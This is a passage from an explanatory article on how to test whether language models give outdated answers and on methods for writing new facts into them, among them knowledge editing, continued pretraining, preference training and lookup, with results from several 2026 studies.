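Suppose a model gives the new answer to 70 of 100 dated questions, but gives the old answer to the plain version of 49 of those 70. U is then 49/70, or 70%. If the model also gives the old answer to the plain versions of the other 30, a test with only plain questions would show 79 outdated answers, and an evaluator might attribute them all to missing knowledge. A test with only dated questions would show 30 and miss the problem most users would encounter.

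The test also needs recommendations that did not change, asked in the same four ways. If mentioning a date makes the model change its answers to these too, some of its new answers are probably guesses. The evaluator can also check for guessing by naming a revision that never took place and counting how often the model invents a change.

The questions should be open-ended. In evolveQA, an earlier test that Phan and Nguyen cite, models often picked the current answer from a list but wrote an outdated one when they had to answer freely. The grader should record whether an answer gives only the old fact, only the new one, or both, and if both, which comes first.

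The evaluator should run all of these tests with the system prompt that users will get, including any date in it, and check whether the model was thinking. Some models in the Vietnamese study thought on nearly every question even though the researchers had switched thinking off. The evaluator should also ask each question several times. When Phan and Nguyen repeated the plain questions three times with Claude Sonnet 5.5, only 56% of the addresses got the same grade every time.

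## Whether new facts can be written into a finished model

If a model has stored a new fact but still answers with the old one, adding a date to the question may be enough to get the new answer. A developer whose model never stored the fact, and who doesn't want to depend on lookup, has to write it into the parameters by knowledge editing or by continued pretraining on newer text. Either method can get the model to answer a question about the new fact correctly, but a correct answer alone is weak evidence that the update worked.

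### Four tests for a change of mayor

Suppose a model has stored that Ruth Adler is the mayor of Westhaven, an invented city. In October 2026, Tomas Reyes replaces her, and the developer updates the model.

| What to test | Example questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the new fact | As of December 2026, who is the mayor of Westhaven? | Tomas Reyes |
| The consequences follow | Which office does Tomas Reyes hold? Where was Westhaven's mayor born? | Mayor of Westhaven; Reyes's birthplace |
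| Other knowledge survives | Who was the mayor of Westhaven in 2024? Who is the mayor of the next city? | Ruth Adler; the same as before |
| The model uses the new fact by default | Who is the mayor of Westhaven? | Tomas Reyes |

An update that merely swaps one name for the other would pass the first test but fail the question about 2024.

Researchers who study editing have their own names for most of these tests. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) list reliability (the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit), generalization (it still does when the question is reworded), locality (its answers to unrelated questions stay the same) and portability (it gets the consequences of the new fact right). They found that many studies leave out portability.

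### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME, the best-known editing method, in 2022. To locate a fact, they gave a model a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original hidden states one at a time. The states that brought the answer back were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. This suggested that the fact was stored in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

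ROME treats one matrix W in such a block as a store of pairs. A vector k that represents "Westhaven" goes in, and a vector Wk that represents facts about the city comes out. To change the mayor, ROME searches for an output v\* that makes the model write "Tomas Reyes". It then alters the matrix so that Westhaven's vector, k\*, produces v\*:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

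Here C summarizes the vectors that the matrix usually receives, which helps to keep the change away from common inputs. Some of the correction still reaches other subjects. For another vector k, the output moves by the share

$$s=\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

of the correction made for Westhaven. If s is 0.1 for a neighboring city, the facts about that city move by a tenth of the correction. One such shift may do no harm, but a thousand edits produce a thousand shifts. The edit also works only from Westhaven to Reyes, so the model may still fail to say which office Reyes holds.

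MEMIT, which the same group published in 2023, calculates the changes for many facts together and spreads them over several layers. It could insert up to 10,000 facts in one batch.

### Why expectations for editing fell

In 2023, Cohen, Biran and colleagues used RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits, to test whether changing one fact in a model also changes its answers to related questions. The leading editing methods often failed to change those answers, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used the editing methods ROME and MEMIT to change one fact after another. The models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then broke down abruptly.

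Newer methods can handle more successive edits, but still too few for regular updates. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested its method, RoSE, on up to 40 successive edits. On Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. Vietnam's administrative reform alone would have required thousands of edits.

Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. They measured how much the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B normally vary in each direction. If an edit moves a hidden state by c in some direction, the relative change is

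$$R=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c|}{\sigma}$$

where n is the number of text samples and σ/√n is the typical variation in that direction. In one late layer, the largest σ is more than 100 million times the smallest. A tiny change can therefore exceed anything the model normally produces in the weakest directions, and a single edit often does so in many of them. This doesn't fully explain why reasoning suffers, because directions that hardly vary may have little effect on the answers. Ren and colleagues do not assume that these directions are important.

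Their experiments are stronger evidence. They varied the number of edits and the complexity of the facts, and found that editing consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A simple lookup system did better than every method that changed the models' parameters, in every condition.

Some editing tests probably exaggerate the damage by asking a model to accept something false. One edit in the test set MQuAKE-CF, for example, moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, which contradicts far more of what a model has stored than a new mayor of Westhaven would. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that for 38% of the edits in MQuAKE-CF, the subject and the original answer appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles. After training on edits of such well-known facts, Llama 3.1 8B got only 17.9% of related questions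 right.

### Training on invented events

Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers carries a different risk. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts slowly this way and, once they have learned them, give more false answers about things they previously knew. A plausible reason is that the training rewards a model for stating things it has no stored basis for.

Zheng and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by also training models to abstain. They invented 41 events set between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon in Japan and a football World Cup, so no model could have stored the facts. In the main experiment, they inserted 542 facts into three open models with four to eight billion parameters.

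A larger model, GPT-4.1, wrote 210 news articles and about 28,000 question examples, roughly 52 per fact. Each example pairs a good answer with a bad one, which might be outdated, invented or an unnecessary abstention. If a question can't be answered from the inserted facts, abstention is the good answer. The researchers trained the models on the articles, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the good answer more probable relative to the bad one.

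| Model | Best result with facts in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% |

The training helped most with questions about consequences, such as what a World Cup would do to the local economy. Models that had only the facts in the prompt averaged 32.7% on these questions and often abstained. The trained models had practiced similar questions, so they may have scored higher partly because they were more willing to answer.

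For single facts, putting the information in the prompt worked better than training, with an accuracy of 90.9%. Almost two thirds of the questions where the prompt did better had numerical answers, such as a wind speed. When Zheng and colleagues also gave the trained models ten looked-up facts, this weakness disappeared.

Models kept their other knowledge only when the training data also included facts that had not changed. In a separate test with 100 false edits, training on the edits alone cut Llama's accuracy on unaffected questions from 54% to 10%. When examples of unchanged facts were added, accuracy was 52%.

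Some models also remained at risk of hallucinating. After training on the event data alone, correct abstentions on unanswerable questions about the invented period fell from 81% to 69% for Llama and from 77% to 63% for Olmo, even though 40% of the examples rewarded abstention. Adding general training data raised the rate to 83% for Llama but only 66% for Olmo. Gemma improved with or without the general data.

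### Continued pretraining on newer web pages

Continued pretraining uses ordinary text, so nobody has to write dozens of questions about every fact. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it on six open models that had not been post-trained. They trained each model on about six billion tokens of educational web pages collected after its cutoff. Only 30 to 40% of the page addresses were new. The rest were repeat visits to known pages, which could show the models older facts again.

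The test questions came from daily news before and after each cutoff. The table shows the share of true/false questions that went from wrong to right (gained) and from right to wrong (lost), and the net change on multiple-choice questions, all in percentage points.

| Model | True/false before cutoff, gained / lost | True/false after cutoff, gained / lost | Multiple choice before, net | Multiple choice after, net |
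|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 / 9.3 | 25.3 / 13.1 | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 / 12.3 | 21.5 / 16.7 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 / 13.1 | 20.6 / 15.6 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 / 8.5 | 16.0 / 14.2 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 / 10.4 | 18.1 / 13.2 | −2.6 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 / 10.2 | 10.7 / 11.8 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

Öncel and colleagues estimate from 191 results across different settings that a model loses about 0.6 correct answers for each additional one it gains. This probably overstates how much knowledge the models lost. Every model lost more correct true/false answers about events after its cutoff than about earlier events, though it could hardly have known about the later ones. Most of the lost answers about later events must have been lucky guesses, and some of those about earlier events probably were too.

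The gains are uncertain for a similar reason. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the new training text ended. Five of the six models improved on these too. The average gain across all six was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main questions from after the cutoff. They take this as evidence that the models did not just memorize pages. But much of the improvement may come from better background knowledge or guessing, since the models could not have read about most of these events. The multiple-choice results are more convincing, because five of the six models gained more on the newer questions than on the older ones.

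The OLMo and Gemma models gained more overall than the Llama models, which were originally trained on more text. Öncel and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models learn new facts less easily, though six models are too few to separate the effect of heavy training from other differences between the families.

The training did little harm to general abilities. Average scores on 13 other tests stayed within 0.01 of the original, and the largest single loss was 0.06, on a common-sense test. A larger set of 40 billion lower-quality tokens added little. For Gemma, the news score peaked at a moderate learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) and collapsed at higher ones. The gains remained after instruction training. Subsequent preference training increased them for OLMo and slightly reduced them for Llama.

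### Starting from a model that has had post-training

Updating a finished model also risks damaging what post-training added. Chen and colleagues faced this risk when they built Thomson, a legal, tax and news model, from the finished open model Qwen3.5-397B. They trained it on 200 billion tokens, split about equally among the company's documents, rewritten versions of those documents, and general text to preserve older abilities.

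Training on this mixture weakened the model's general abilities, so they blended the parameters from before and after:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+m\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With m = 0.3, each parameter moves 30% of the way to its new value. Chen and colleagues found that strong training followed by a small m gave higher scores than gentle training, both in the target subjects and on general tests, after the same post-training. Updating only a small set of added parameters also protected general abilities, but the model learned less about the target subjects. Öncel and colleagues found no such disadvantage, possibly because their models had no post-training to lose.

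The finished Thomson model scored 54.4% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.1% for Qwen. The score had fallen to 49.9% after an earlier stage that adjusted the model's values, but later training recovered the loss. Scores rose from 24.8% to 28.5% on Humanity's Last Exam and fell from 54.0% to 48.3% on a test of computer tasks.

These figures are good evidence that old facts can survive a large update, but weak evidence that the model learned new ones, because none of these tests covers recent changes. The model also went through preference training and reinforcement learning between the blending and the final scores.

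### Updates that damage popular facts

A small, narrow update can do more damage than billions of tokens of varied text. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) linked 432,562 checked facts in a graph, where two facts are neighbors if they share a person, place or thing. They trained four models on false replacements for facts, such as "Lyon is the capital of France", using 150 question pairs for each replacement and 500 about other subjects. They then tested each model on facts up to five links away from the replaced one that it had previously answered correctly.

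In all four models, facts with popular answers (those shared by many facts in the graph) were more likely to turn wrong. Updates to popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though this pattern was clear in only one model. Similar names explain little of the damage, because fewer than 1% of the tested pairs had very similar names, while about 36% of all answers turned wrong.

In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the answers about neighboring facts became wrong, but so did 75% of those about facts five links away. After two models were trained on 100 edits from another test set, 77% and 90% of their correct answers about different people and places became wrong. Much of the damage therefore seems to be general and may have little to do with errors spreading from one fact to the next.

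To limit it, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+0.1\sum_{x} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{before}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{after}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

L_new measures how poorly the model has learned the new facts. The second part measures how far its answer probabilities have moved on a few questions x about popular facts, so training discourages changes to those answers. In the Qwen3.5-9B experiment, this reduced the average share of ruined answers from 80% to 68%, while protecting randomly chosen facts reduced it to 75%. A model that loses two thirds of its correct answers is still unusable.

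### The order of the original training text

A developer can also prepare for updates before the model is finished. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) generated yearly records about 25,000 invented people, including their employers and the cities where they worked. They trained some small models on the records in chronological order and others on the same records shuffled, then changed one fact at a time. They stopped each update when the new answer became more probable than the old one.

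The models trained in chronological order needed 27 to 58% fewer steps. At the largest size, 682 million parameters, changing an undated fact took 49 steps instead of 118. Zhao and Zhu explain the number of steps N with

$$N=\frac{D_0}{\eta A \lVert g_0\rVert_1}$$

where D₀ is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, A is a constant fitted to the data, and the last term is the size of the first gradient (how strongly the parameters respond to the new fact). The gap was often similar for both kinds of model, but the models trained in order had larger gradients.

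These models were poor at recalling earlier years, so they would fail the question about Westhaven's mayor in 2024. Zhao and Zhu solved this by shuffling the older records and ordering only the recent ones. Their model answered well about both periods, needed 16 to 44% fewer steps than a fully shuffled one, and forgot less when updated. Editing methods benefited too. AlphaEdit, which is designed to preserve other knowledge, caused up to 63% less forgetting.

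Training on records in date order may also help a model use the newest fact by default. After a short period of this training, Gemma 2 9B answered 98% of undated questions with the latest value, up from 42%. But the records were simple and their dates were known. Ordinary web pages are harder to put in order, because a page's date may not match the period it describes.

### Paraphrases and self-training on news

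A single article may state a fact only once, and a model needs more repetition than that. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, created the repetition artificially for 128 Japanese news articles about culture and entertainment. The articles appeared after the cutoff of the model they updated, Llama 3.1 8B. Each round has three stages:

1. The model trains on 200 paraphrases of each article.
2. It trains on 50 question-and-answer pairs about each article.
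3. It answers the same questions itself, and DPO makes the correct answer more probable relative to the model's own.

Accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.54 after one round and peaked at 0.68 over seven rounds. Training on the question pairs alone never raised accuracy above 0.26, and leaving out any one stage also made the results much worse. With 500 question pairs per article, accuracy reached 0.82 after two rounds.

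The score of 0.82 comes from 100 questions, so chance could move it by about eight points. The test questions were new, but they were generated from the same articles and by the same method as the training questions. With 500 training questions about a text of some 500 Japanese characters, many test questions were probably close to training questions. The score is evidence that the model learned the facts, but not that it could work out their consequences.

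DPO may also have improved the style of the answers more than the knowledge behind them. In one published example, the model correctly named three songs after the second stage but added a false claim about the charts, so the grader rejected the answer. After DPO, the model named only the songs, and its answer passed.

In the version with 50 question pairs, the score on a Japanese conversation test fell from 4.42 to 3.81 over seven rounds. Yamamoto and Kawahara call the loss of general ability minimal, but this is a substantial drop in exchange for learning 128 short articles.

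### Contrasts in clinical guidelines

In medicine, an update often has to replace one plausible recommendation with another. For some inoperable thyroid cancers, for example, new US guidance puts immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment ahead of the scan that used to be routine. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) built training questions around such differences.

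Researchers showed Qwen3 4B current recommendations from cancer guidelines and asked whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded the answer it preferred and had it explain the difference. Another model turned this material into patient cases in four formats. In the most successful format, extended matching, several related cases share a list of possible answers, so answering them requires working out which recommendation fits which patient.

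In the main test, the model had to determine the stage of 1,992 cancer cases. The general medical test covers tasks from clinicians' conversations.

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Cancer staging | General medical score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Short answers | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 0.237 |
| Basic lookup | 59.6% | 0.177 |
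| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Most of the gain came from training on the recommendations in any form, since even the fill-in-the-blank version gained almost four points. AlphaEdit taught the model almost nothing and removed most of its general medical ability, which fits the results of Ren and colleagues. Basic lookup also lowered the general score, perhaps because such a small model cannot reliably ignore irrelevant pages.

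The staging test covers all current standards, not just the recommendations that changed. The model also generated the rejected answers itself, and some may never have been in any guideline. It may therefore have become better at staging cancer without replacing much outdated knowledge. A fairer test would check the model's answers on each changed recommendation before and after training, and include unchanged recommendations for comparison.

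### What retraining and lookup offer instead

Full retraining is the most reliable way to combine old and new text, because the model learns from all of it together. It can also fill large gaps that a short update can't. But it takes far more computation. OLMo 2 7B was originally trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly 700 times as many as Öncel and colleagues used for their update. Retraining doesn't guarantee that a model will use the new fact by default either. Many current models didn't with Vietnam's provinces.

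Lookup is the only practical choice for a fact that changed this morning. But it adds work to every answer, while updating the model takes the same amount of work however many people use it.

The final training run for Thomson cost less than $450,000, and HalluHard's searches cost about one cent per answer. As a rough comparison, the same money would pay for searches on roughly 40 million answers. A law firm may never need that many, but a popular chatbot could use them up within days. The comparison favors lookup too strongly for large services, because the Thomson run also paid for much more than new facts, and favors training too strongly for small ones, because developing the whole Thomson pipeline cost about $40 million.

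Zheng and colleagues found that the two approaches also work well together. A developer could use training for facts that many people ask about and lookup for exact numbers, rare facts and recent changes.

### An experiment with 24 monthly updates

The main uncertainty is what happens when updates accumulate. Öncel and colleagues tested one update, Zheng and colleagues inserted all their facts at once, and PASTA's seven rounds repeated the same articles. Zhao and Zhu tested successive updates, but in a model with only 110 million parameters.

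If each update destroys a share f of the facts stored earlier, the share that survives n updates is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a model loses 1% of the facts with each update, 79% remain after 24 updates, compared with only 29% if it loses 5% each time. A 1% loss is easy to overlook after one update, so testing a single update can't show how well the facts will survive many. The loss per update may also grow as updates accumulate, as it did with ROME and MEMIT.

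Researchers could test this with an open model of about 30 billion parameters whose training text is public, such as the largest Olmo 3. They would train it further on new web text every month for two years and repeat post-training when necessary. Each month's text would also include 1,000 invented changes, such as new mayors and revised guidelines, each covered by between one and 100 documents. Some of the invented offices would get a new holder several times.

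After every update, the researchers would run all four tests on the new changes, on those from every earlier month, and on a few thousand facts the model had stored at the start. They would compare the updated model with the original model using lookup, with the updated model using lookup, and with models retrained from scratch at 12 and 24 months on all the text up to that point. Retraining is expensive even at this size, but without it they couldn't tell whether a missed fact was lost in the updates or was too rare to learn in the first place.

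If the updated model stayed within about three points of the retrained one on all four tests after 24 months, monthly training could keep a model current for at least two years. If the updated model kept up for 12 months and then fell behind, developers would know roughly how often to retrain. If the original model with lookup did as well as the updated model with lookup, the monthly training would not be worth its cost.
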